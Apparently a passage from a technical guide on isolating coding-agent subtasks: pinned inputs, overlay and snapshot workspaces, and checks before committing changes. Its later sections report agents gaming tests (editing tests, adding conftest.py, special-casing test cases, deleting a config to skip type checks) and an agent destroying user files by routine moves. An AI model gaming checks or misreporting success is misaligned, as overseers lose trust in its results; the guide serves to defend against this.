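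According to Docker's *Architecture*, Docker's product for running agents normally gives the sandbox direct access to the files in a directory the user passes to it, and any change takes effect on both sides immediately. In clone mode, the user's repository instead appears read-only at `/run/sandbox/source`, and the agent works on a private clone.

Clone mode protects the repository from the agent, but the user can still change it during the run. An agent that goes back to `/run/sandbox/source` an hour later may find different files from the ones it cloned. Cloudera's data directory also holds the project's current files, including any created since the last run. These mounts are read-only but not pinned. Pinning them would require copying the files, checking the copy against the manifest and mounting the copy.

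Docker's sandboxes make an exception for "skills" (files of instructions that agents load when they need them). Supported agents share a store of skills and can write to it unless the user opts out when creating the sandbox. A mistaken edit by one agent can change how the next one behaves, even if both have identical project files. The manifest should therefore include instructions along with the other inputs.

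### Retries, failures and pinned mistakes

Pinned read-only inputs make retries comparable, and they let ten subtasks share one copy of the test dataset without any of them changing it for the others.

Pinning also helps explain why something stopped working. Suppose the date tests pass on Monday and fail on Thursday. The orchestrator compares the two manifests and finds that only the time-zone package in the package bundle differs. It then repeats Thursday's run with Monday's bundle. If the tests pass, the new package is the likely cause. If the manifests had been identical, the orchestrator would have looked instead at the agent's edits or at things the manifest doesn't cover, such as the computer's clock.

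Such comparisons can go wrong if the agent works from a converted copy of an input, such as the text extracted from a PDF. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by storing the original file's hash with every extracted record. When the file changes, the hashes no longer match, and the system marks the record as stale until it extracts the text again. The paper's agent did better on two benchmarks of office work when it could use both the originals and the extracted text. But hash checking was active whenever the agent could use extracted text, so the experiments don't show how much the checking contributed.

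A matching digest doesn't show that the contents are correct. If the test dataset has the wrong answer for a leap day, every attempt receives it, and a diligent agent will change correct code to match. Repeating the subtask can make the error look more credible, because separate attempts all arrive at the same result. A malicious package that was in the bundle when it was hashed will also pass the check every time.

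### Updating a pin

Pinned software misses security fixes as well as bad releases. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) estimates the effect by simulating how the packages used by 20,000 JavaScript projects would have changed over a year. In the simulation, pinning each project's direct dependencies raised the average number of packages with known vulnerabilities from 2.13 to 2.70 per project, and the average number of outdated direct dependencies from 5.96 to 8.78. These figures probably overstate the harm for a careful team, because the simulation fixed each package at the oldest version the project allowed and assumed that nobody ever updated it.

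The benefit was also smaller than expected. A typical GitHub project in the sample named 11 packages directly but pulled in another 150 through them, and pinning the 11 left the 150 unpinned. In projects with more than about 498 packages, pinning direct packages even increased the number of places where an unwanted update could arrive, because npm installs several versions of the same package when strict version requirements conflict, and each version may bring in further packages. He and colleagues therefore advise application developers to lock the complete set. The bundle in the date example already does this, but it still becomes outdated like any other pin.

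Updating an input should be a separate decision, so that retries stay comparable. It is better to let running subtasks finish with the old manifest and to change one input at a time. The update can itself be a subtask. *VulnBump* (2026), a benchmark in which agents replace vulnerable packages while keeping the tests passing, provides a workable layout. The repository starts from a pinned git commit, the existing packages are already installed, and the agent can write only to the repository and a scratch directory. The agent can also reach the package registries to download the new versions.

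Tests check that the application still works with the new version, so they can miss a malicious release that doesn't break anything. *Preflight* (2026) installs and runs packages in a restricted container and records which programs they start, which files they leave behind, which secrets they read from the environment and which addresses they try to contact. It then compares these records between versions. If a date library starts reading access keys, for example, the new version deserves a closer look before anyone pins it. The comparison would miss harmful code that stays inactive during the trial run.

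How quickly to update depends on the reason for the update. A fix for a vulnerability that attackers are already using should go in as soon as it passes the checks. For routine releases, it makes sense to wait a little so that others can find problems first. Waiting doesn't catch everything. He et al. cite an earlier finding that malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Popular packages attract more attention and are probably caught sooner. After the update, the orchestrator should keep the old bundle for as long as anyone may need to repeat an earlier run or roll back.

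## Giving the subtask files it can change and throw away

An agent that can only read its inputs can't produce anything, so each subtask also needs a workspace where it can write. Six arrangements are common: a full copy, a Git worktree, an overlay filesystem, a filesystem snapshot, a container and a small virtual machine. They differ mainly in which files they cover, meaning which files the agent gets a private version of. Deleting the workspace deletes the agent's changes to those files, but changes to any other file remain.

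A workspace doesn't confine the agent. A full copy or a worktree is an ordinary directory, so an agent that runs `cd ..` may reach and change the original files next to it unless the sandbox blocks writes there.

### Six kinds of workspace

The simplest workspace is a full copy of the project directory. It includes the files that Git ignores and has its own Git history. Copying takes time and disk space in proportion to the project's size. Some filesystems, including XFS and Btrfs on Linux, can save most of that time and space with reflink, a feature that makes the copied files copy-on-write.

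A command run in a copy can still change the original. For example, a Python virtual environment (a project's private set of packages) stores the absolute path of its original directory, so an agent that runs the package installer in the copy may install packages in the original project. The harness can prevent this by mounting the copy at the original's path inside the sandbox.

A Git worktree takes less disk space because it shares the repository's history, but it contains only the tracked files at one revision, without ignored files or the user's uncommitted edits. The agent often has to reinstall the project's packages before it can run the tests. The harness described in caliban's *Worktree Isolation* can instead put symbolic links in the worktree to large directories in the parent's project, such as `node_modules`. This saves space, but an agent that updates a package through the link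 updates it for the parent too.

A worktree also doesn't fully protect the repository itself. According to Git's manual, a worktree shares everything with the main repository except a few files such as `HEAD`, which records what is currently checked out. Branches and the stash are shared, so an agent that runs `git stash drop` in a worktree can destroy changes the user had set aside. Hooks, which are scripts Git runs automatically at moments such as a commit, are also shared, so a hook the agent writes may run outside the sandbox the next time the user commits. Blocking writes to the shared repository would prevent these problems, but then the agent couldn't commit. A private clone prevents them while still letting the agent commit.

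An overlay filesystem shows the agent a complete project but stores any changes the agent makes in a separate directory. It covers everything below the directory where the harness mounts it, including ignored files, and takes almost no time to set up.

Btrfs and ZFS can take a snapshot of a whole directory tree almost instantly, because the snapshot is copy-on-write. Zhong and colleagues object that people would have to move their existing files to one of these filesystems, and that rolling back a whole filesystem can discard the user's own recent work along with the agent's. The second problem arises only when the agent works on the live files. If the harness gives the agent a writable snapshot instead, the harness can delete that snapshot without affecting anyone else.

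A container has its own filesystem, usually an overlay on the container image. Deleting the container therefore discards changes to system packages and the home directory too, which deleting a copy of the project wouldn't do. It doesn't discard changes to directories mounted from the host, which often include the project. Containers also share the host's kernel, so a malicious program may be able to escape through a kernel flaw.

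A small virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder and lets the agent have administrator rights inside the machine but not on the host. Some can also save the memory of running programs. As with a container, any folder shared with the host is still exposed.

| Workspace | Covers | Misses | Cost | Still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Everything in the copied directory | Files elsewhere, running processes | Grows with the size of the project | Kernel, caches outside the copy |
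| Git worktree | Tracked files at one revision | Ignored files, uncommitted edits, files outside the repository, running processes | Writing out the tracked files | Kernel, Git history, branches, stash and hooks |
| Overlay | Everything below the mount | Files elsewhere, running processes | Copying each file when it first changes | Kernel, unchanged files (read-only) |
| Filesystem snapshot | Everything in the chosen tree | Files elsewhere, running processes | Little, but the files must be on a suitable filesystem | Kernel, unchanged data on disk |
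| Container | The container's own filesystem | Mounted directories, running processes | Starting the container and its programs | Kernel, mounted directories |
| Small virtual machine | Its disk, and its memory if saved | Shared folders | Memory for a second kernel, slower snapshots | Hardware, shared folders |

### An overlay with three files

Suppose the directory `src/dates` contains three files, `parse.py`, `format.py` and `legacy.py`. The harness creates an overlay on top of the pinned repository with this command:

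```
mount -t overlay overlay \
  -o lowerdir=/inputs/repository,upperdir=/run/upper,workdir=/run/work \
  /workspace
```

The lower layer is the pinned repository, which the overlay never changes. The upper layer starts empty and receives the agent's changes. Linux uses the work directory for its own intermediate steps. The agent sees only `/workspace`, where the two layers appear as one. It reads the first file, edits the second and deletes the third. The orchestrator then discards the changes.

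| Step | Lower layer | Upper layer | Visible in the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `parse.py`, `format.py`, `legacy.py` | Empty | All three originals |
| Read `parse.py` | Same | Empty | All three originals |
| Edit `format.py` | Same | Edited `format.py` | `parse.py`, edited `format.py`, `legacy.py` |
| Delete `legacy.py` | Same | Edited `format.py`, deletion marker for `legacy.py` | `parse.py`, edited `format.py` |
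| Discard | Same | Deleted | Nothing, until the harness mounts a new overlay |

Programs read unchanged files directly from the lower layer. When a program opens `format.py` for writing, Linux first copies the whole file to the upper layer, and the program then changes the copy. When a program deletes `legacy.py`, Linux can't remove it from the lower layer, which must not change, so it creates a deletion marker called a whiteout in the upper layer. Brown explains in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, that a whiteout is a special file with the deleted file's name. The whiteout hides the file in the lower layer and doesn't appear in the workspace.

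To discard the changes, the harness unmounts the overlay and deletes the upper layer. The next attempt gets a new, empty upper layer on the same lower layer. Ten subtasks can work on the repository at once, each with its own upper layer. The lower layer must not change while they run, because Linux doesn't define what an overlay will show if the files underneath change. Pinned inputs are safe to use as the lower layer for this reason, but the user's live project isn't, since it could change during a run.

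The upper layer also lists what the agent changed, including files that Git ignores. The list can include files whose contents haven't changed, because Linux copies a file to the upper layer when a program opens it for writing, even if the program then changes nothing. Changing a file's permissions normally copies it too. If the agent deletes a directory and creates a new one with the same name, Linux marks the new directory as "opaque", which hides everything in the old one without a separate whiteout for each file. A program that looks only for whiteouts would miss those deletions.

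Renaming large files and directories can be slow in an overlay. On an ordinary filesystem, renaming a 4 GB file takes a moment, because only its directory entry changes. In an overlay, the new name has to go in the upper layer, where an ordinary file must be stored with its contents. Linux therefore copies all 4 GB to the upper layer, gives the copy its new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. For directories, Linux by default refuses the rename with an error that normally means the destination is on another disk, and the `mv` command responds by copying the entire directory. The `redirect_dir` setting avoids this for directories, but renaming a single file still requires copying it.

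How much data the overlay must copy when a file changes depends on the underlying filesystem. *DeltaBox* reports that on XFS with reflink, an overlay's copies share their data with the originals, so an edit duplicates only the 4 KB blocks it overwrites. This sharing should also let renames avoid duplicating the file's data, as long as both layers are on the same filesystem. On ext4, which many Linux systems use by default, the overlay has to copy the whole file.

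### How YoloFS avoids the copying

In an overlay, the upper layer has to mirror the directory structure that the agent sees, which is why a renamed file takes its contents along. YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, stores contents and paths separately. It has three parts:

- The **file store** is a flat directory that holds each new or changed file under a number.
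- The **override tree** lists the paths that differ from the original files. Each one leads to a numbered file in the store, to another location among the originals, or to nothing.
- The **journal** is a file on disk that records every change to the override tree in order.

Suppose the agent edits `format.py`, deletes `legacy.py` and renames a 4 GB file from `history.csv` to `archive.csv`. The override tree then contains four entries:

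```
src/dates/format.py    ->  file 1 in the store
src/dates/legacy.py    ->  nothing
data/archive.csv       ->  original data/history.csv
data/history.csv       ->  nothing
```

The rename adds two entries and copies no data. If the user discards the changes, YoloFS clears the tree, the store and the journal. If the user commits them, YoloFS puts file 1 in place of the original `format.py`, deletes `legacy.py` and renames the dataset. The agent can't commit its own changes. YoloFS still copies a whole file to the store when a program first opens it for writing, so changing one byte of the dataset takes as much copying as in an overlay on ext4.

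The journal also lets YoloFS save intermediate states with little work. An overlay has one upper layer containing the combined effect of everything the agent has done. To save a state, the harness has to freeze that layer and put a new one on top, and file lookups get slower as the layers accumulate. YoloFS only writes a marker in the journal. After the marker, a program that opens file 1 for writing gets a new copy, file 2, while file 1 keeps the earlier contents. To return to the marker, YoloFS replays the journal entries that led to that state and installs the override tree they produce.

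By default, YoloFS takes a snapshot after every command, so an agent can undo a single bad command and keep the rest of its work. Going back doesn't delete anything from the journal, so the agent can return to an abandoned state if going back was a mistake, and a reviewer can see what the agent tried.

Zhong and colleagues compared YoloFS with OverlayFS, the overlay filesystem built into Linux, and with BranchFS, a research filesystem that lets agents try several alternatives. They read and wrote a 1 GB file in 4 KB pieces on an ext4 disk. The percentages are changes in speed compared with plain ext4. "Cached" means the file was already in memory.

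| Operation | Plain ext4 | YoloFS | OverlayFS | BranchFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential read from disk | 0.5 GB/s | 0% | +1% | −3% |
| Sequential read, cached | 2.5 GB/s | +1% | −23% | −62% |
| Sequential write | 0.9 GB/s | −2% | −15% | −85% |
| Random read from disk | 0.03 GB/s | −2% | 0% | −17% |
| Random read, cached | 2.3 GB/s | 0% | −19% | −93% |
| Random write | 0.8 GB/s | −1% | −12% | −84% |

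OverlayFS lost no performance when the data came from disk, because the disk was the bottleneck. These figures exclude the initial copying, because the file was already in each system's writable area.

In a more informative test based on real development work, the researchers built the Linux kernel, then repeatedly edited it, rebuilt it and made git commits. YoloFS was as fast as ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS, partly because each snapshot required remounting the overlay. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build, then failed because of a bug.

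OverlayFS also couldn't take more than about 50 snapshots the way the researchers mounted it, because the list of layers became too long for the mount command. *DeltaBox* uses a different method to add layers to a running overlay and reached 500, the most OverlayFS allows.

An 18% slowdown rarely matters for a subtask that spends much of its time waiting for a language model. YoloFS is more useful when an agent takes many snapshots or renames large files on ext4, but it is a research system that needs its own kernel module and supports only two Linux versions, whereas OverlayFS comes with Linux.

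### Why restoring the files isn't enough

YoloFS, like most of the other options, restores files but not running processes. Suppose the agent on the date upgrade keeps a Python session open. It edits `format.py`, loads the file in the session and runs a test, which passes. It then decides the edit was a mistake and restores the old file. Python doesn't reread a file it has already loaded, so the session still uses the edited version. The next test in that session passes with code that is no longer on disk, and the agent may report success. The same test fails when the orchestrator runs it in a new process.

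Restoring only the processes causes the opposite problem. A program may go back to a point where it had just listed ten files, even though two of them no longer exist. It may also have a file open for writing whose contents have since changed.

One solution is to start again from the original files and repeat every command up to the chosen point. In *DeltaBox*'s tests this took 14.2 seconds on average, with 4% of the time spent copying the files, 45% restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes, and 51% repeating the commands.

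### Saving files and processes together

DeltaBox saves the files and process memory at the same moment. It is built for agents that explore many possible solutions and often return to an earlier state. On average, one step of such a search changed about 0.005% of the files' data and 12% of the process memory, so DeltaBox is designed to save only the changes.

DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS for the files. To save a state, it freezes the upper layer and adds a new one, without unmounting the overlay or stopping the programs that are using it. To restore a state, it switches back to the layers that existed then, which takes 0.19 milliseconds. If a program still has a file open from before the switch, DeltaBox connects the program to the right version the next time it uses the file.

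DeltaBox saves processes using "fork", the Linux operation by which a process duplicates itself. Forking is quick because the duplicate's memory is copy-on-write. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as the saved state. To restore that state, it forks the frozen duplicate. It also writes the process to disk in the background, in case it later has to remove the frozen duplicate to free memory.

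The files and the memory have to match, so DeltaBox saves them only between commands, when no program is halfway through writing a file. When it restores them, it waits until both are in place before giving the agent its next command.

Saving a state took 10.83 milliseconds on average, while the agent was waiting for the language model anyway. Restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds from a frozen duplicate and 9.29 milliseconds from disk. The table compares these times with those of other methods. The ranges are rough figures from the paper, and the single values are averages the researchers measured on the same code-repair tasks. Firecracker is a program that runs small virtual machines, and E2B is an agent sandbox system that uses Firecracker.

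| Method | Time to save | Time to restore | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker commit and restart | 50 ms–10 s | 1–10 s | Yes | No |
| Btrfs or LVM snapshot | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s | Yes | No |
| Firecracker snapshot | 200 ms–2 s | 120–700 ms | No | Yes |
| Firecracker with separate disk snapshots | 648 ms | 2.57 s | Yes | Yes |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 425 ms | Yes | Yes |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | Yes | Yes |

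Docker's commit command saves a container's files as a new image but leaves out the memory of running programs, so they have to start again in a container made from that image. Firecracker's own snapshot saves memory but not the disk, so a harness that restores it without a matching disk snapshot creates the inconsistency described above.

These differences add up in a search. The searches in the test saved a state about 26 times and restored one about 28 times, which takes roughly 40 seconds at E2B's speeds. In replays of recorded searches, E2B took 64% to 86% longer than the model calls and commands alone, and DeltaBox took 1% to 2% longer. For an ordinary subtask, which the orchestrator discards at most once, the difference is about half a second.

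DeltaBox's speed comes with higher memory use and weaker isolation. Every saved state keeps a frozen process in memory, and without limits memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 saves. To reduce this, DeltaBox can delete old frozen processes and fall back on the slower disk copies. Isolation is weaker because all branches of a search run in one virtual machine and DeltaBox saves only the files in the task's repository. If the agent installs a package in a system directory, the package remains after a rollback, and other branches can use it. External effects also remain after a rollback.

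### Starting a new process for every action

The alternative is to make sure that no process holds anything worth saving. Zhang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *TenonAgent*, use this approach for a different purpose. Their system saves memory by shutting down an agent's sandbox while the agent waits for the language model and building a new one for the next action. This works only if nothing important disappears with the old sandbox, so they set four conditions:

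- The harness keeps the conversation and the record of progress outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a new process and doesn't need a server, shell session or open connection left over from an earlier one.
- All changes that later actions need are in designated directories. Everything else can come from the original image.
- The action and every process it started have ended, and the harness has recorded the result.

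Before shutting a sandbox down, TenonAgent stops sending it new actions and checks the conditions. It then copies the designated directories to permanent storage and records what it needs to rebuild the sandbox. It deletes nothing until these steps are done, and if a check or a copy fails, it keeps the sandbox. When the agent is ready to continue, TenonAgent starts a fresh sandbox from the same image and puts the saved files back. It doesn't repeat earlier commands or restore any process memory.

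When Zhang and colleagues ran live agents, the conditions were met at 93.4% of the points between actions in software repairs and at 100% in scientific data analysis. The agents ran on Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal harness that already starts a new shell for every command, so a harness with persistent sessions would probably meet them less often. Shutting down and rebuilding took about two seconds each time for the software repairs and about four for the data analysis.

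The same conditions solve the consistency problem when an agent goes back to an earlier state. If all lasting state is in files and every action starts a new process, restoring the files restores everything inside the sandbox. The harness would need to keep earlier versions of those files. TenonAgent doesn't need these versions, but an overlay or snapshot can provide them. In the Python session example, the test would run in a new process, read the old `format.py` and fail as it should.

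Some work does need a running program. If the date upgrade includes tests against a local web server, one script can start the server, run the tests and stop the server within a single action. This doesn't work for a long debugging session, or for a program that takes several minutes to load its data.

### Choosing a workspace

For most subtasks on Linux, the best choice is a container with an overlay on top of the pinned inputs and a new process for every action. This setup covers ignored files and system packages as well as the project, and the harness can discard the changes by deleting the container and the overlay's upper layer. A retry should get a new container rather than a cleaned-up old one.

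There are good reasons to depart from this:

- **Overlays aren't available.** A full copy does the same job. It is often fast enough, especially with reflink.
- **The agent will edit or rename very large files.** The workspace should be on a filesystem with reflink or snapshots, such as XFS or Btrfs.
- **The subtask runs untrusted code or needs administrator rights.** It should run in a small virtual machine, with the overlay inside it.
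- **The agent will often go back to an earlier point, and restarting its programs is slow.** Saving processes becomes worthwhile here. At 14 seconds per restore, the 28 restores in a typical DeltaBox search would take about six and a half minutes.

A Git worktree is convenient when several agents edit tracked files in a repository that has a recent backup. It shouldn't be the only protection for a repository whose branches or stashed changes exist nowhere else.

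## Deciding whether to keep or discard the changes

Every check should come before the harness starts copying a subtask's changes into the parent's files, because until then discarding the changes loses only the subtask's work.

### The closing procedure

The procedure has seven steps, and most of them rely on the ones before.

1. Stop every process that the subtask started. A test server or a tool that reformats files may keep running after the agent's last reply and change a file that a reviewer has already read. Many harnesses also keep a helper program running inside the sandbox between commands, as *DeltaBox* points out. The harness should therefore shut down the whole sandbox, not just the programs it knows about, and then make the workspace read-only.
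2. List every changed path, including new, deleted and renamed files and changed permissions. The harness makes this list from outside the sandbox and computes a digest of the workspace at the same time. Without the list, a reviewer sees only what the agent chose to mention. Filtering the list can hide important changes too. Longshot, a system that runs many coding agents in cloud sandboxes, leaves generated files out of its list of differences to reduce noise, and it counts the lock file `package-lock.json` among them. A reviewer who relies on that list could miss a changed package version.
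3. Refuse the result if any path lies outside the declared write set. Dropping only the stray file isn't enough, because the agent's tests may have passed thanks to that file. If the change turns out to be necessary, the orchestrator can widen the write set and run the subtask again. Without this step, the date upgrade could also alter the release script, and a reviewer would have to notice it among dozens of legitimate edits.
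4. Run checks that the subtask couldn't edit. Otherwise the agent can pass by weakening the checks.
5. Review the changes. Skipping the review means accepting every mistake that the tests don't cover.
6. Apply all the changes or none of them. A partial result is a combination of old and new files that nobody has tested.
7. Record the result's digest, together with the manifest's digest, the outcome of the checks and the name of whoever approved. Without this record, nobody can show later that the files in use are the ones that passed.

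The harness should check the files against the digest from step 2 again just before applying them, so that the approval covers exactly the files it applies. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a similar rule for pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a repository. If anyone adds a commit after GitHub's AI reviewer has approved a pull request, the approval lapses.

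### Checks that the subtask couldn't edit

An agent can change a test's result without editing the test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which examines how coding agents cheat on automatic checks, lists changes to prepared test data, stored correct outputs and the markers that tell a test program to skip a test. In one of its examples, an agent acknowledged an instruction not to modify tests and then added a file to the test directory. With pytest, a common test program for Python, adding a `conftest.py` file can change how every test in its directory runs. The harness should therefore replace the whole test directory with the pinned version, not just overwrite the files it expects.

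When the agent finishes, Longshot runs the TypeScript compiler in the agent's sandbox to check for type errors, but only if the project contains `tsconfig.json`. The agent can therefore avoid the check by deleting that file, or make it easier to pass by loosening the file's settings.

The date upgrade is harder to check because the agent has to edit some of the tests. The orchestrator can run the project's other tests from the pinned revision, then the original versions of `tests/dates`, and finally the agent's new versions. An original test may fail only because the new library formats a date differently on purpose, but each failure shows the reviewer a specific change that needs a reason.

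Read-only tests prevent only some kinds of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. An agent that follows the task can't pass such tests, so every pass is cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of tasks from real repositories, despite instructions to stop and report flawed tests. Making the tests read-only was effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing them, but it didn't stop agents from writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the result needed to pass it. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

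A reasonable compromise is to show the agent most of the tests and hold some back. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for cheating, removes a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without the agent's knowledge. Code that handles only the visible cases is then likely to fail the hidden ones.

Agents also need an acceptable way to give up. When *ImpossibleBench* let agents flag a task for a person and stop, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. These are 2025 models, so current rates may be quite different, but the option is easy to offer. Longshot, for instance, lets an agent end a task as "partial", "blocked" or "failed" as well as "complete".

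Running the tests also runs the agent's code, which may be harmful. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that a repository's automated checks may have access to secrets. By default, they don't start on changes from Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, until a person approves. Administrators can turn off this approval requirement to get results faster. A safer way to save time is to run the checks automatically in a new sandbox with no secrets or network access.

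### What a review adds to the tests

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much bad work gets past tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with automatic tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

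Some rejections were about style. In others, the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these results probably understate what a current agent could do with a round of corrections. Even so, they suggest that passing tests are weak grounds for a commit.

Reviewers sometimes reject good work. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. They couldn't run tests during the review, which may have made them more cautious. Valid solutions seldom failed the tests: when maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found a valid solution for only one issue.

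### A crash while applying the changes

Suppose the date upgrade adds a function to `format.py` and changes `parse.py` to call it. If the machine loses power after the harness copies `parse.py` into the parent's project but before the harness copies `format.py`, the application will fail because the function doesn't exist. It would be worse if the old and new files ran together but disagreed about whether the day or the month comes first, because the application would then store wrong dates without any error.

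YoloFS, a research filesystem from Zhong and colleagues, commits changes one path at a time, so an interruption could leave some changes applied and others not. Zhong and colleagues explain how YoloFS recovers changes still awaiting review after a crash, but they don't cover a crash during a commit.

The usual solution is to prepare the complete new version next to the old one and then switch to it in a single operation. If the application finds its project through a symbolic link, the harness can create a second link to the new directory and rename it over the first. Other programs always find either the old link or the new one. Before renaming the link, the harness has to make sure that the new files have reached the disk.

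In a Git repository, the harness can put all the changes in one commit and then move the branch to it. If a crash interrupts the update of the working files, the harness can repeat the update from the commit, which contains the whole result. If files have to change in place, the harness must first save the old versions and a list of intended changes. After a crash, it uses these to finish the changes or restore the old versions.

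None of these methods should overwrite edits that someone else has made to the parent's files since the subtask began.

### Restoring a snapshot when a command fails

A much simpler approach lets the computer decide after every command. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, which is 0 for success and something else for an error. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Boyang Yan uses this number as the trigger for a rollback. His prototype sorts commands into three groups:

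- It runs commands that it considers safe, such as `ls` and `git status`, without taking a snapshot.
- It blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, such as `rm -rf /`.
- Before any other command, it copies the project. If the exit code isn't 0, it restores the copy and reports an error to the agent. If the exit code is 0, it deletes the copy and the changes stay.

Yan tested this on a Python project of about 250 MB with a very small language model of 26 million parameters. He used ten scenarios, five with valid commands and five with syntax errors, destructive commands or conflicting packages. He reports that, in 20 attempts per category, the prototype ran every read-only command, blocked every command on the list, rolled back every failure and kept every valid change.

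Installing a package took 6.51 seconds with the prototype and 4.69 seconds without it. Copying accounted for most of the difference. Yan reports the increase as 14.5%, but 1.82 seconds on top of 4.69 is about 39%. A copy-on-write snapshot would remove most of the extra time.

The perfect scores are weak evidence that exit codes are a good trigger. The list blocked the destructive commands before they ran, so the rollback was never tested on them. The categories also omit the two cases in which the trigger makes the wrong decision: a command that does damage and returns 0, and a harmless command that returns an error.

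An exit code only indicates whether the program carried out its instructions, so a command can do damage and still return 0. If an agent deletes the wrong directory, the command returns 0 and the prototype then deletes its copy, which was the only way to restore the directory.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* describes harm done by routine commands. A product manager reported that Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a directory, failed, and carried on as if the directory existed. It then moved his files there and overwrote all but one of them. When the destination doesn't exist, the usual move command renames the file to the destination's name, so each file can replace the one before it, and each move returns exit code 0. A rollback based on exit codes would have undone the failed attempt to create a directory, which changed nothing, and kept the moves that destroyed the files.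 The error message might still have made the agent notice its mistake.

The opposite mistake is common in programming, where errors are often useful results. According to pytest's *Exit codes*, the program returns 1 when some tests fail and 5 when it finds no tests. Suppose the agent on the date upgrade runs one script that corrects 12 files and then starts the tests. If 199 tests pass and one fails, the exit code is 1 and the rollback removes the corrections to all 12 files. Edits from earlier commands survive because the snapshot dates from just before the script. The rollback may also delete the test report that would have explained the failure.

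Small differences in how an agent writes a command can reverse the decision. In most Linux shells, `pytest | tail` shows only the end of the test output and normally returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even when tests fail.

An exit code is still useful for cleaning up after an operation that should either finish or change nothing, such as a package installation that fails halfway. But it shouldn't determine which changes reach the parent's files. Longshot passes the exit code of its type check to the orchestrator along with the changes, so a failed check doesn't delete anything.

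### Showing the agent what its commands changed

An agent is more likely to notice hidden damage if it can see which files a command changed. Claude Code had failed ten of the 11 tests of hidden damage that Zhong and colleagues ran. They repeated the tests on YoloFS with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. After every command, the agent received a list of the files the command had created, changed or deleted, and it could return to an earlier snapshot. The researchers didn't tell it to look for damage.

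The agent undid the damage in eight tasks and accepted it in three. In all 11, the original files remained intact because the user had not yet decided whether to keep the changes.

| How the command hid its effects | Tasks | Undone by the agent | Accepted by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A build file that calls another script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A chain of three or more steps | 2 | 2 | 0 |
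| A compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The agent did about as well with compiled programs as with readable scripts, which suggests that the list of changes helped it more than reading the code would have. For example, it noticed that a code checker had deleted two files, considered this unusual for such a tool, and discarded the changes.

In the three tasks where the agent accepted the damage, the changes looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to another directory and deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. An installation script replaced the project's settings with defaults for a live system. The third command, presented as a repair for configuration files, reset them. Only someone who knew what the user wanted could have recognised these as mistakes.

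The projects had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to spot. A real build may change thousands of files, and a reviewer could miss one bad deletion in the list. The paper also gives only one outcome per task, and Anthropic has released newer models since, so eight out of 11 isn't a dependable success rate. YoloFS didn't seem to make the agent too cautious, though. On 112 routine file operations, including requested deletions, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without.

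### Who should have the right to commit

The agent that did the work shouldn't decide whether to keep it. If the agent misunderstood the task, it will judge the result by the same misunderstanding, as in the three accepted cases. If an attacker has taken over the agent through planted instructions, it will approve whatever the attacker wanted.

The sandbox should block the agent from approving its own changes. YoloFS rejects a commit request from any process that runs inside the agent's view of the files. GitHub restricts its Copilot cloud agent to a single branch and doesn't let it approve or merge its own pull requests.

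The orchestrator is the obvious choice to review the changes because it assigned the task, but if its instructions were wrong, it will probably approve a result that follows them. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes a rule against the same problem among people. In repositories that require approvals, the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task doesn't count, so someone else has to approve.

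The review of a subtask's changes can be less strict if someone can still discard them later. An orchestrator working in its own discardable workspace can accept the changes without asking anyone, because whoever it reports to can still reject them. The last commit, into files that people use, should need approval from someone other than the orchestrator.

A person doesn't have to make this decision every time. Since September 2026, GitHub has let administrators count its AI reviewer's approval toward the required number of approvals. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. This makes sense for files such as documentation, where a bad change does little harm. A person should decide on changes to release scripts or login code, especially if the reviewer and the author use the same model and may overlook the same things. An AI reviewer should also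 judge the changes before it reads the author's explanation, for the same reason that Anthropic's command filter never receives the agent's explanation.

### Discarding everything or keeping partial work

An agent that fails has often done something useful first, such as finding the bug, installing the right packages or repairing nine files out of ten. Discarding everything loses that work, but continuing from a failed attempt can be worse than starting again.

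*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) compared the two approaches on five programming tasks, with five runs of each task. Every run used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had a budget of a million tokens. One method spent the budget on three fresh attempts. The other made one attempt, saved snapshots of the whole sandbox along the way, and started up to two new agents from promising snapshots. Fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of 25 runs, and continuing from snapshots solved it in 6.

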